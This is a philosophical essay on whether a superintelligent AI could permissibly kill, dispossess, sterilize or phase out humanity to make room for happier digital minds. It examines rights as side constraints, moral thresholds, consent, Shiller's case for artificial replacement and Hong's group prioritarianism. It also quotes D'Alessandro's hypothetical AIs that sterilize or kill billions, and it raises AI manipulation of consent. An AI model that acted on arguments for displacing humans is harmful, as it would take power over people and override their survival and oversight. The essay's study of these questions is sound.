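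This combination needs a far smaller weight than addition alone, but it favors existing people too much. If an AI could either save one dying patient or ensure that future generations exist, it would have to save the patient and let humanity die out. The result is also very sensitive to the exact weight. With a weight of 9, each claim to an equally good life is strong enough to count, and 10⁴⁵ of them easily outweigh the claims of everyone alive today.

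The cutoff can also rank options in a cycle, for the same reason as the factor-of-ten rule that Masny considered for Parfit's principle.

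## Do people have rights against being killed or displaced for greater value?

However much extra weight an AI gives to existing people's interests, a large enough gain in value would still permit it to kill them. But if the living person has a right not to be killed, the AI may not kill her even when doing so would make the outcome better. Someone who defends this right can accept the total view's ranking of outcomes and still say that the AI must not choose KILL.

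Having a right against being killed is different from having one's death given a very heavy weight, though the two can look alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes a case in which they lead to different verdicts. W is about to kill three innocent people, and A can stop him only by killing a fourth, B. If killings are simply very bad outcomes, A should kill B, because one killing is less bad than three. On Nozick's account, A may not. He treats rights as side constraints, which limit what each agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing the number of rights violations.

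A superintelligence that tried to minimize killings would kill one innocent person to stop a rival AI from killing three, but one that treated the right not to be killed as a side constraint would refuse. This right alone wouldn't oblige it to stop the rival by other means, because Nozick's basic rights are negative, meaning they only limit what others may do to a person. A right to protection has to come from somewhere else, such as a contract.

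### Separate lives

Nozick bases side constraints on the fact that people have separate lives. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid worse pain later, which makes sense because she gets the benefit. Utilitarians treat society in much the same way, and accept a loss to one person when others gain more. Nozick objects that the loss and the gain go to different people, because society is not a larger being that experiences both. This is true of KILL, where the living person loses everything she has left and none of the 20 artificial beings is a later stage of her life.

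The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two gaps in Nozick's argument. First, a utilitarian need not believe that society is a kind of person. She can hold that it is rational to reduce harms wherever they fall, and that going to the dentist to avoid worse pain later is a special case in which all the harms fall on one person. Second, even if gains in one life can't make up for losses in another, it may follow only that a person has no duty to sacrifice herself. Nozick must also show that others wrong her if they impose the sacrifice, and the encyclopedia calls his support for this claim suggestive but not compelling.

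Nozick may also claim too much in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons might give everyone some protection against sacrifice without making that protection absolute.

These gaps matter less to someone who already believes people have this right. Most people are more certain that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for his organs than they are of any theory about why, but a superintelligence might want such a theory.

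### The argument from rights

The case against KILL has three premises:

1. Existing people have a right not to be killed.
2. Merely possible beings have no right to be created.
3. An AI may not violate someone's right merely to make the outcome better.

The AI may not choose KILL because doing so would violate the living person's right, whereas choosing KEEP would violate no one's.

The second premise is the easiest to defend. Pummer writes that there can be no "ghostly" complaints against not creating happy people, and a being that never exists also seems unable to hold a right. Even if it could, a right to be created would be a right to other people's help. A dying patient has no right to a stranger's kidney, so it would be odd if beings who don't exist had a right to the matter in existing people's bodies.

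The first premise raises the question of what gives people this right. Nozick mentions reason, free will, moral agency and the ability to shape one's life according to an overall plan, which he thinks makes a life meaningful. Newborns have none of these yet. McMahan thinks the constraint against killing is stronger for beings with greater psychological capacities, and he accepts that newborns are in principle replaceable. Anyone who thinks newborns also have this right needs a different basis for it, perhaps membership in the human species.

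If capacities determine how strong a right is, artificial minds might also have stronger rights than we do. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a super-patient, though they note that some philosophers think no being can have a higher moral status than a human. A superintelligence might regard a human's right as we regard a monkey's. This would make the living person's right easier to override, but it would not justify KILL by itself, because a super-patient that doesn't exist yet has no right to be created.

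Even if KEEP violates nobody's rights, that doesn't show that it is permissible. An act can be wrong without violating a right, as many people think Clare's choice is. If PHASE OUT also violates nobody's rights and produces a far better outcome, the AI may have a duty to choose it.

### Singer's pigs and people

The third premise is the hardest to defend, since some protections that look like rights turn out to be harms that benefits can outweigh. In the *Taking Life* chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) cites the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen, who thought that the pig had a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon. Without that demand, farmers would not breed pigs. Meat eaters cause one pig's death but also another's birth, and if the new pig's life is as pleasant as the rest of the old one's would have been, there is no overall loss. Singer calls this the replaceability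 argument. He thinks anyone who holds the total view must accept it in principle, because on that view animals are rather like receptacles for pleasure, and breaking one does no harm if its contents go into another.

Singer also applies the argument to people. If it is good to create happy lives, and the planet can hold far more happy mice than happy humans, we should remove almost all the humans to make room. In another example, parents order a clone of each newborn child, altered so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clone lives happily until surgeons painlessly kill it for its organs. It would never have existed without the demand for organs, just as the pig would never have existed without the demand for bacon. Singer thinks it is hard to accept the argument about pigs and reject the one about clones without favoring humans merely for their species.

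Singer exempts beings who see themselves as existing over time and want to go on living. Some animals may be conscious but have no desires about the future. He thinks that if one of these animals died in its sleep and a new one took its place, this would be no different for their awareness than if the same animal had fallen asleep and woken up. A person who falls asleep may be hoping to finish her studies or have children, and killing her would frustrate those hopes.

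However, his exemption isn't a right, because under preference utilitarianism other preferences can outweigh her desire to live, however much that desire counts. Singer's comparison of preferences to debts doesn't change this. In a comment published with Singer's chapter, the philosopher Leslie Francis replies that other satisfactions could still outweigh an unpaid debt unless the debt has absolute weight, and she finds it implausible that it does.

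McMahan has the same worry about his own view, since enough happy new people could outweigh the priority he gives to existing ones. For this and related reasons, he rejects utilitarianism and adds a constraint against killing anyone who has not made themselves liable to be killed.

Nozick and Singer thus rely on nearly the same fact, that people have plans for their lives, and draw different conclusions from it. Nozick asks why one shouldn't maximize the total meaning in people's lives. An AI that did so might replace us with beings whose plans were longer and more elaborate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Ralf Bader's answer that because people can lead meaningful lives, others have to let them decide how to live. In his view, rights are not a means to the goal of meaningful lives. This is a reasonable interpretation of what plans require, but a utilitarian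 who cares about plans can consistently reject it.

### Four ways to displace people

An AI could displace people by dismantling them, taking what they live on, preventing them from having children, or taking resources that nobody has claimed. A right not to be killed clearly covers only dismantling.

An AI that takes people apart for their atoms both kills them and uses them. Some philosophers think the basic right is the right against being used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a version in which nobody may use another person's body, labor or talents without consent, even to produce good consequences. This explains why a surgeon may not kill a patient for his organs, although a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five workers toward one. The surgeon needs the patient's body, but the bystander would save the five even if the other track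 were empty.

But an AI could kill everyone without using anyone. Suppose it surrounds the Earth with solar collectors and people freeze in the dark. The AI doesn't use the people it kills, because the artificial minds would do just as well if humans had never existed. According to the encyclopedia, on a theory based only on the right against being used, whether such killings are wrong depends on their consequences, and here those favor the AI. A defender of humanity therefore needs to appeal to a right against being killed for any purpose. She can still let the bystander divert the trolley, because he redirects an existing threat, while the AI creates a new one.

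**Taking what people live on.** If an AI seizes someone's only food and she starves, most people would say it killed her. This is harder to say if the AI buys farms from willing owners and their former customers go hungry. Shulman and Bostrom warn that humans could lose out to digital minds even if nobody violated anyone's rights. Competition might push wages down to the cost of running a machine, which could be too little for a human to live on.

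Even Nozick, who defends strong property rights, limits them. He adapts John Locke's condition that people may not take unowned things in a way that leaves others worse off, and applies it to later ownership too. If every water hole in a desert but one dries up, for example, the owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes. For the same reason, people could claim enough land and energy to live on. Course notes from Pomona College suggest a stronger claim, that the needy might have first claim to goods as a side constraint on owners. The notes add that it is hard to say what an individual must do to respect the rights of someone in need on the other side of the world. This would be less of a problem for an AI that controlled the world's food supply.

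These claims might not let people keep their homes. In part of his book, Nozick permits some violations of a person's boundaries without her consent, as long as she gets full compensation. Elsewhere he treats the owner's choice as decisive. If compensation is enough, the AI could move everyone into excellent underground cities and take the Earth's surface. If the owner's choice is decisive, a single farmer could refuse to leave. Either way, KILL remains forbidden, because the AI can't compensate people it has killed.

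**Preventing people from having children.** Future humans have no more right to be created than artificial minds do, so any right that protects them has to belong to their would-be parents. Forced sterilization violates people's rights over their own bodies, but an AI with a respectable moral theory might disagree. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro considers the common view that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Every child will suffer some harm, so if parents may cause this harm only when the benefits are dramatically greater, having an ordinary child might be wrong.

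An AI that accepted this reasoning might expect people to use it to create a vast number of new beings. D'Alessandro suggests that it could then consider it permissible to sterilize everyone nonlethally, at least compared with helping to create so many lives. He uses this example to show that an AI could follow popular moral principles and still be dangerous, and doesn't endorse the AI's conclusion.

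An AI could also bring about PHASE OUT without touching anyone. A right to have children is usually a right against interference, and it doesn't guarantee the means to raise them. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. They expect societies would restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs. If an AI owned nearly everything, such a rule would allow it to end humanity by refusing to lend anyone the money. To prevent this, the claim to a livelihood would have to include enough to raise a family.

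**Taking unclaimed resources.** Nobody lives in the distant galaxies or has worked on anything there. An AI that filled them with artificial minds would leave existing people no worse off than if the galaxies had stayed empty, so it would satisfy Nozick's condition. Humans might reply that natural resources belong to everyone equally. Dividing the Milky Way's 100 billion or more stars equally among eight billion people would give each person at least 12. But under this principle new minds would also get shares once they existed, so it doesn't justify humans owning everything.

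Rights therefore support a claim to survive, probably a claim to a livelihood, and little else. People could still be very well off. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of all resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it could be more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because even 0.01% would be far more than humanity has now. They offer this division as a sensible compromise, and the case for it doesn't require humans to have a right to their share.

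### How much value would be enough?

Many philosophers who believe in side constraints think these can be overridden in extreme cases. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, report that on some views constraints may be overridden, especially to avoid catastrophe. Nozick left open whether the constraints in his own view could be. In a standard example, a hidden nuclear device will kill up to a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Threshold deontologists hold that the torture is wrong if it would save only two lives but permissible if it would save enough, perhaps a thousand.

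If the benefits to new beings count, a large enough gain will exceed any finite threshold. Newberry's largest estimate, 10⁴⁵ digital lives, comes to about 10³⁵ for each existing person, so even a threshold of a trillion to one would offer no protection.

But as with extra weight, the answer depends on how much the AI would give up by sparing people. If they keep only the Earth for a century, the AI gives up 10¹⁴ digital lives, or 12,500 for every existing person. If everyone lived for 1,400 years, it would give up 175,000 per person. A threshold of a million to one would then protect them even if a new life counted as much as a life saved, but a threshold of a thousand to one would not.

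This calculation assumes that the threshold rises with the number of people killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a sliding scale and contrasts it with a fixed threshold, at which constraints stop applying however serious the violation. If saving a million lives meets a fixed threshold, and new lives count as much as lives saved, the 10¹⁴ lives far exceed it. So a fixed threshold could allow an AI to kill everyone on Earth for a gain that would be too small on a sliding scale.

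It is hard to say where any threshold should be, or why a thousand lives should be enough but not 900. The encyclopedia also describes the strange consequence that, if the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it may be permissible to endanger one more person so that killing an innocent person to save them all becomes permissible. An AI could reach the threshold without endangering anyone, by designing happier minds until the gain from killing people was large enough.

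Someone might avoid these problems by making the right absolute. D'Alessandro points out that nearly everything an AI does has some tiny chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on all such risks would leave it unable to act. If the ban applies only above a certain probability, the choice of that probability will again be arbitrary. The AI also needs a way to choose between two forbidden acts. If it can't avoid causing either a thousand deaths or human extinction, it should choose the thousand deaths.

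### Do uncreated beings count toward the threshold?

A defender of humanity could keep a finite threshold and deny that possible beings count toward it. Particular people will die if nobody stops the nuclear device, whereas no artificial being loses anything if the AI chooses KEEP. Failing to create a happy being wrongs nobody, and that remains true for 10⁴⁵ of them. Thresholds are also usually about preventing something terrible, and a peaceful world of eight billion people isn't terrible just because it could have contained happier minds.

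But whether a threshold is met doesn't depend on how many people we would wrong. Suppose an asteroid will kill a million people unless we kill one innocent person. If killing him is forbidden, we wrong none of the million by letting them die, but their deaths still count in deciding whether it is forbidden. The essay *Saving lives vs creating lives* accepts that failing to create someone doesn't wrong them, but argues that avoiding wrongs isn't all that matters and that we always have some reason, though a weaker one, to benefit possible people. On that view, new lives count toward the threshold at a discount, and no ordinary discount would offset 10⁴⁵ of them.

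Suppose a virus will painlessly make everyone sterile unless we kill one innocent carrier. Nobody else will die early, and nobody alive minds being in the last generation. Someone who would kill the carrier so that humanity continues is counting people who don't exist yet, so she can't refuse to count artificial minds just because they don't exist yet. If she would spare the carrier, she can consistently ignore both, but then even the loss of every future generation would not justify killing one person. Defenders of humanity who regard extinction as the worst possible catastrophe may find this hard to accept.

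Ignoring happy possible beings but not miserable ones creates another danger, because future suffering could still count toward the threshold. D'Alessandro describes an AI that thinks creating new beings is wrong and wants to minimize its own future wrongdoing. If it expected people to make it help create 10²³ or 10³⁸ beings, it would readily kill about 10¹⁰ people first. One could prevent this by letting happy lives offset miserable ones but giving happy lives no further weight. Then a mostly happy future could not justify killing anyone, either to bring it about or to prevent it.

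McMahan accepts that no constraint is absolute and that replacing a person could be permissible in extreme conditions. He suggests it may be enough if such conditions never arise in practice. That is reassuring when the potential killers are human, since no surgeon or dictator could create 10⁴⁵ happy people by killing someone, but a superintelligence might be able to. The danger would be greatest if it could not get nearly as much value by going elsewhere.

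### Would consent change the verdict?

People can waive their rights. A boxer who agrees to a fight isn't wronged when his opponent punches him. Similarly, if the living person freely agreed to die so that the AI could use her resources, KILL would not violate her right not to be killed, at least if she is entitled to give up her life. There might still be other reasons against killing her, and her consent wouldn't oblige the AI to do it.

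Each person can waive only her own right. If 99% of people agreed to make way for artificial minds, the AI would still not have permission to kill the other 1%. The consent of a solid majority, which Haggstrom wanted before anyone launched a superintelligence, would therefore not be enough to make KILL permissible. Babies and young children can't consent, so even if every adult agreed, there would still be people the AI may not kill.

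Silence doesn't count as agreement either. Nozick joked that "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on". Predicted consent seems no better. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to donate a kidney still has to ask her, and the same seems true of an AI that correctly predicts people would welcome replacement if they knew more and thought more clearly.

Explicit consent could also be worthless if the AI had manipulated people into giving it. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the reverse case, in which humans design digital minds to support human privileges. They ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's preferences to guarantee its consent, and compare this to genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions. A similar worry applies to an AI that is far better at persuasion than any human and spends years convincing people that they should make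 way for better minds. They might all sincerely consent, but it would be hard to tell whether the AI had informed or manipulated them.

Consent matters more in PHASE OUT. If everyone freely decided not to have children and left their property to artificial minds, humanity would end without anyone violating a right. If one couple did want a child, the AI would wrong them by sterilizing them, but respecting their choice would hardly be enough to keep humanity going.

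## How long would existing people's claims protect humanity?

Under PHASE OUT, an AI can respect the claims of everyone alive today by waiting until they have all died. At current life spans, this would take a little over a century. If medicine instead held everyone's yearly risk of death at 0.07%, half of today's people would still be alive after about 990 years, and the last of the eight billion would die after roughly 33,000 years. Even that is very short compared with the 10¹¹ centuries in Newberry's largest estimate for digital minds.

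The protection could also fail while today's people are all still alive. Once super-beneficiaries exist, any priority we give to those who exist applies to them too.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should choose something like PHASE OUT for itself. According to his Artificial Replacement Thesis, once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

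He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, so that they can fall in love, feel joy and write novels. He also assumes that leaving out our worst traits will be comparatively easy. Evolution shaped humans for survival rather than happiness, so we age, want things we can't have, and are often cruel to one another.

The moral part of the argument starts from a principle many people accept, that we should not make ourselves better off when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice changes who those generations will be. Shiller calls this the Future Nonmaleficence Principle and applies it to damaging the climate for profit, a case much like Parfit's cheap energy policy. He argues that anyone who accepts it should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle, that we should greatly improve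 the well-being of future generations when this requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us, again even if it changes who they are.

Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help, so they might accept the first principle and reject the second. Shiller replies that this distinction is hard to apply when our choice determines who will exist. Suppose one policy leads to a generation with 60 units of well-being each, and another leads to different people with 80 each. Neither policy moves anyone from one level to the other. A ban on lowering future well-being can then only forbid choosing the 60 when the 80 is available, which is the same as a duty to choose the 80. One could instead measure harm against the path history is already on, but Shiller doubts there is a definite path when the future depends so heavily on what we decide.

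Shiller also argues that nearly every large policy will do both good and harm in the far future. If only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything, so we have to give some weight to the good. This argument shows less than he needs, because good effects could offset bad ones without giving us any further reason to produce them. His first argument is better, but it doesn't work against someone who thinks the climate policy wrongs nobody, as strict narrow views imply. Shiller calls these views interesting but extreme. A defender of humanity who wants to condemn both reckless climate policies and PHASE OUT will need a different objection to PHASE OUT.

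Shiller excludes force and suicide. He imagines one generation having artificial children instead of biological ones, or humanity slowly dwindling. If every couple had exactly one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would shrink to about one after 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may permit people to have biological children.

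One objection Shiller considers is that obstacles and failures may give our lives depth, so that perfect creatures would be worse off. He answers that designers could include obstacles, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if human lives already had the best possible mixture of success and failure. Nobody teaches a child to waste money so that she will value financial security more later. Another suggestion is to improve humans instead of replacing them, but Shiller expects this to be harder than starting from scratch, and even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. A third objection is that variety is valuable. He thinks artificial creatures could differ from one another much more than humans do, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

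He admits that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He thinks it is reasonable to doubt that artificial minds can be conscious, but that this doubt doesn't settle the moral question if they can be.

### The wishes of the last generation

On a narrow view, the only possible objection to PHASE OUT is on behalf of living people who want humanity to continue. The original three-option example did not include such wishes. Suppose that being in the last human generation would lower the living person's well-being from 100 units to 95. PHASE OUT is then impermissible on a hard narrow view, because no benefit to new beings can make up for her loss. If existing people's well-being instead counts *w* times as much as everyone else's, KEEP is worth 100*w* + 100 and PHASE OUT is worth 95*w* + 100,000, so KEEP is better only when *w* is above 19,980.

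Even on the hard view, the AI can easily remove this protection by offering the living person enough extra years of good life to add six units, which makes her better off under PHASE OUT than under KEEP. She might insist that no number of years could make up for the end of humanity, but most people probably do not care about their distant descendants that much.

How much she loses also depends on what she wants to continue. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly by providing a "collective afterlife", human-like lives that go on after we die. If he is right, someone who hopes that others will finish her research or remember her name loses little under PHASE OUT, but someone who wants biological grandchildren could lose a great deal.

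It is also unclear whether an unfulfilled wish is bad for a person who never finds out. If only her feelings matter, an AI could avoid this harm entirely by letting everyone believe that humanity will continue. People who find this appalling probably think that wishes matter for their own sake. But some living people want artificial minds to succeed us, and their wishes would have to count too.

Existing people's wishes protect humanity for longer if the AI chooses repeatedly. If it makes one plan today and sticks to it, the people of 2200 are possible beings, and on presentism neither their lives nor their wishes count. But if it chooses again in each generation, the people alive in 2200 will exist by then and have the same claims we have now. The protection continues as long as each generation wants children and can raise them. An AI with this narrow view could therefore end humanity within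 a few generations or preserve it indefinitely, depending on how often it applies the view.

### Loyalty to our own kind

Many people would oppose PHASE OUT even if it made nobody's life worse. Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, concedes that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to defend. She objects because she prefers her own kind, which she compares to preferring her family. She would not sterilize her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same way about humanity.

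Panickssery accepts very gradual change to humanity if each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when our apelike ancestors slowly became human. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees, and take over the planet. Even a slow PHASE OUT is like the llama story. If extinction were nearly inevitable, she would prefer a worthy AI successor to nothing.

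A commenter replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, which he tries hard to suppress. An instinct gives us a reason only if we endorse it on reflection. Another commenter answered that the urge to hurt people sabotages our other goals, whereas we can prefer humans without giving up anything else. The first disagreed, since he also values happiness and variety, and a world reserved for humans might contain less of both. The first commenter's argument is stronger, though many people do endorse their loyalty to humanity on reflection.

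The comparison with families also limits what loyalty can achieve. Panickssery notes that it would be odd for her to tell you to prefer her family to yours, and it may be just as odd to expect an AI to share her loyalty to humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people have used similar appeals to justify racial oppression. One could avoid the comparison with racial oppression by favoring members of our communities rather than those who share our biology, but this would include many digital minds. An AI that had worked beside someone for years as an adviser or assistant would have a closer tie to that person than a human stranger far away.

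### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a different kind of attachment, a bias toward keeping valuable things that exist even when we could replace them with something more valuable. If you cheerfully destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you treat the first as a mere container for beauty. This is close to the complaint that the total view treats animals and people as receptacles for pleasure, but Cohen extends it to things without well-being, such as works of art and his own Oxford college.

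This makes his view more useful against PHASE OUT than any argument about harm to individuals. Today's humans will die under PHASE OUT and may die under KEEP, but humanity can outlast its members, as a college does. If the human species is valuable in itself, we have a reason to preserve it even if no one would be worse off without it.

Cohen's bias is not absolute, according to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay. It is easy to share when the new statue would be only slightly better. But the artificial beings in the example would get 1,000 times as much well-being from the same resources, and the bias would have to be very strong to resist a gain of that size. The AI could also satisfy Cohen with few resources, since a species survives if a few thousand of its members do.

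Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, doubts that we have a reason to preserve every valuable thing. A sandcastle can be valuable, but nobody needs to keep it standing forever. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, yet you would happily exchange it for a slightly better one, so someone who believes only pleasure is valuable can't use Cohen's argument against hedonium.

Nebel also shows that after something valuable has been replaced, the bias can wrongly favor the replacement. If Cohen's college turned itself into a Christian rock label that still had some value, the bias would give us a reason to keep the label, whereas a real conservative would want the college back. Something similar could happen to humanity if an AI replaced us, kept our genomes on file, and could later use some of its resources to bring us back. The bias could then favor the artificial civilization,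 because it would be an existing thing of value and humans no longer would.

Nebel discusses two alternatives. On Samuel Scheffler's view, we have reason to preserve something because we value it, so the AI has reason to preserve humanity only if it values humanity too. Nebel's own view limits the bias to things that can fare well or badly, and bases it on concern for their good. This strongly supports preserving living people, but it supports preserving the species only if humanity can fare well or badly as a group, apart from its members.

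Sass (2021) notes in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that a consequentialist could try to explain Cohen's examples without any bias by treating historical significance as a source of value. Replacing an old thing with a better new one would then lose some value. An AI that counted humanity's long history might keep some humans for that reason. But it would still be comparing amounts of value, and the artificial beings would soon have a history of their own.

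### Is extinction worse than the deaths it involves?

Arguments about preserving humanity assume that its end would be bad even if nobody died early. Some people reject this and think extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. The philosopher Émile Torres calls this an equivalence view. People with further-loss views think extinction is also bad because something valuable would be missing afterwards. Torres mostly favors an equivalence view. Torres also discusses pro-extinctionists, who think the world would be better without us, though most of them oppose killing anyone for this.

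If an equivalence view is correct, a painless and voluntary PHASE OUT isn't bad at all. Further-loss views differ on what would be lost if humanity ended. If the loss is future happiness, PHASE OUT provides far more of it than KEEP does. Science, art and moral agency would also survive if the artificial beings had them. So a further-loss view counts against PHASE OUT only if humanity's end would remove something that artificial successors could not supply. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, biological or not, and philosophers who use the word this way don't count PHASE OUT as human extinction.

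Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, criticizes Torres's 2025 article on the subject. He complains that Torres declares the existing literature inadequate without reviewing it properly, relies on imagined superintelligences instead of evidence, and never explains why these three positions are the main ones. These objections concern Torres's methods, and Vilaça doesn't defend a further-loss view against an equivalence view. The complaint about evidence is fair for predicting what AI will do, but an imagined case is enough to test whether a peaceful extinction would be bad.

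Vilaça also objects that Torres associates a paper he wrote with Andrea Lavazza with "digital eugenics". In it, Vilaça and Lavazza proposed that if extinction were imminent and irreversible, it would be better to preserve some human value in silicon successors than to do nothing. Someone who holds this view prefers PHASE OUT to END, but can still prefer KEEP to both.

### When the new beings have claims

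Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, the complications from person-affecting principles "drop away". Humans would keep whatever rights they have, but the new beings may still have a stronger claim than humans to public money, unowned resources and political power.

Suppose a government taxes an economy that AI runs to fund a basic income, and can afford to give eight billion people ten times what they need to survive. A million digital minds become eligible, and their number doubles every month. After 13 months they outnumber the humans and can outvote them on taxes and property. After 17 months, an equal payment for everyone is too small to keep a human alive.

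Paying according to need would be worse for humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Governments could restrict copying or openly favor humans, but either policy would deny digital minds freedoms or benefits that governments grant to people.

A small number of digital minds could have large claims if they ran fast enough. A digital mind that ran 1,000 times as fast as a human brain would experience a year in under nine hours. Shulman and Bostrom note that an existing mind can gain from running faster, which makes speed especially relevant to person-affecting views. Even a narrow view, which gives no weight to the happiness of new minds, has to count 1,000 extra years for a mind that already exists.

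*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish two ways in which digital minds could outweigh us. One mind might gain more than any human could from the same resources, or many ordinary minds might gain more in total. The distinction matters to anyone who refuses to add up small claims. They could still side with a human against a billion digital minds that each wanted a few more minutes of life, but not against one mind that stood to lose 1,000 years.

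### Should we refuse to create them?

If super-beneficiaries would have such strong claims, perhaps we should never let them exist. Shulman and Bostrom attribute an argument like this to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who thinks humans have a moral reason to oppose creating "posthumans" whose needs would take priority over ours. Similarly, a couple may decide against a third child because they would owe it a large part of their income, and they wrong nobody by doing so. On a hard narrow view, the AI would have a duty not to create super-beneficiaries if creating them would make existing people worse off.

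This reason also lasts only as long as the people alive today. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if the losses would fall on a later generation, and our choices determine who will be in it, a narrow view doesn't forbid creating the beings. The view doesn't require creating them either, but it would permit a society to carry out a plan to create super-beneficiaries in 200 years, whatever happened to the humans of that time.

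Refusing to create the new minds would also mean giving up whatever they could do for existing people. Shulman and Bostrom would prefer to create them under an arrangement that leaves both sides very well off. This arrangement would be hard to maintain when one side is far more numerous and capable. They suggest that a large majority of the digital minds could be happy beings who want to keep it and design their successors to want the same. They compare protecting humans in such a world to the protection we already give minorities that are expensive to support, such as elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

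It may be too late to refuse to create any digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom allowed in 2020 that digital minds might already exist to a very limited extent. They think a system can want things in the relevant sense without being conscious, and on some theories well-being consists in getting what one wants. If some current AI systems have well-being, they are among the existing beings whose interests a narrow person-affecting view protects, and an AI that followed such a view would have to consider what it could do for them.

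Existing people's claims might not protect humanity for long. Shulman and Bostrom say it is unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new individual or a second instance of the old one. If copies are new individuals, a narrow person-affecting view gives us no reason to make them. But if they are further instances of an existing mind, running a trillion happy copies might greatly benefit someone who already exists, and a narrow view could favor replacing humans with them.

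*Against AI Welfare* (2025) argues against giving AI systems such claims. It proposes a Precarity Guideline, which bases a being's entitlement to care on how precarious its existence is, not on its potential for suffering, and puts living beings ahead of AI. This might work well for chatbots, but it is less clear why precariousness should determine entitlement to care if an artificial mind could suffer. A superintelligence could also presumably build minds whose existence was as precarious as ours.

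### A guaranteed share for humanity

Hong looks for a theory that would protect humanity even after today's people have died and super-beneficiaries have arrived. Ordinary prioritarianism fails to do this because each new being starts with no well-being. Hong's alternative, Group Prioritarianism, therefore gives extra weight to badly off groups instead of badly off individuals.

Hong motivates the idea with a choice between a nature preserve and a shopping mall. The preserve would let 100 polar bears live with five units of well-being each per year, or 500 in total. The mall would give 1,000 humans one extra unit each, or 1,000 in total, but the bears would die out. Many people would save the bears. One explanation is that biodiversity matters in itself. Hong thinks well-being alone can explain the judgment, if it does more good when it goes to a group that has less.

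To calculate the ideal division, Hong adds up the well-being in each group and takes the square root of each total. Let *x* be the percentage of all resources that goes to humans, and suppose that super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much well-being from a given amount. Then

Value = √*x* + √(1,000 × (100 − *x*))

Value is highest when shifting a little from one side to the other would make no difference. This happens when 1/√*x* equals √1,000/√(100 − *x*). Squaring both sides gives 100 − *x* = 1,000*x*, so humans get *x* = 100/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the new beings are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get about 0.01%, the share in Shulman and Bostrom's proposed compromise.

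With a logarithm instead of the square root, humans get half. The logarithm of 1,000 × (100 − *x*) is log 1,000 + log (100 − *x*), so the super-beneficiaries' greater efficiency adds a constant, which doesn't affect the best division. Other curves give different divisions, and the table includes two that Hong doesn't discuss, which raise each group's total to the power of 0.9 or 0.1.

| Curve | Humans' share if the beings are 1,000 times as efficient | Humans' share if they are 10,000 times as efficient |
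| --- | --- | --- |
| Power of 0.9 | 10⁻²⁵% | 10⁻³⁴% |
| Square root | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Power of 0.1 | 32% | 26% |
| Logarithm | 50% | 50% |

Even 0.1% could be generous if the AI were dividing up the universe. One of Panickssery's commenters suggested that people with ordinary values should get everything within a billion light years, and those with more exotic values the rest. If we could expand to about ten billion light years, as another commenter estimated, the first group would get 0.1% of the volume, the same as Hong's figure. But if the AI were dividing only the resources that sustain eight billion people now, 0.1% would support eight million.

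The square root also makes humanity's survival worth very little. Total value is about 316.4 at the ideal division and about 316.2 with no humans, so the AI would lose only 0.05%. If humans needed more than about 0.4% of the resources to survive, the AI would do better to let them die out. In Hong's example of a universe that can support only 100 humans, a single human uses 1%, so swapping out even the last human increases total value. A logarithm avoids this, because a group with no well-being then makes the outcome infinitely bad.

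### Hong's objections to his own view

The theory so far has the embarrassing implication that oppression can improve the world by creating a new group. A group with 1,000 units contributes their square root, about 31.6. If the other members start to oppress the bald ones, there are now two groups, one with 500 units and one with slightly fewer, which together contribute about 44.7. To avoid this implication, Hong adopts the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, under which populations that contain different groups are incomparable.

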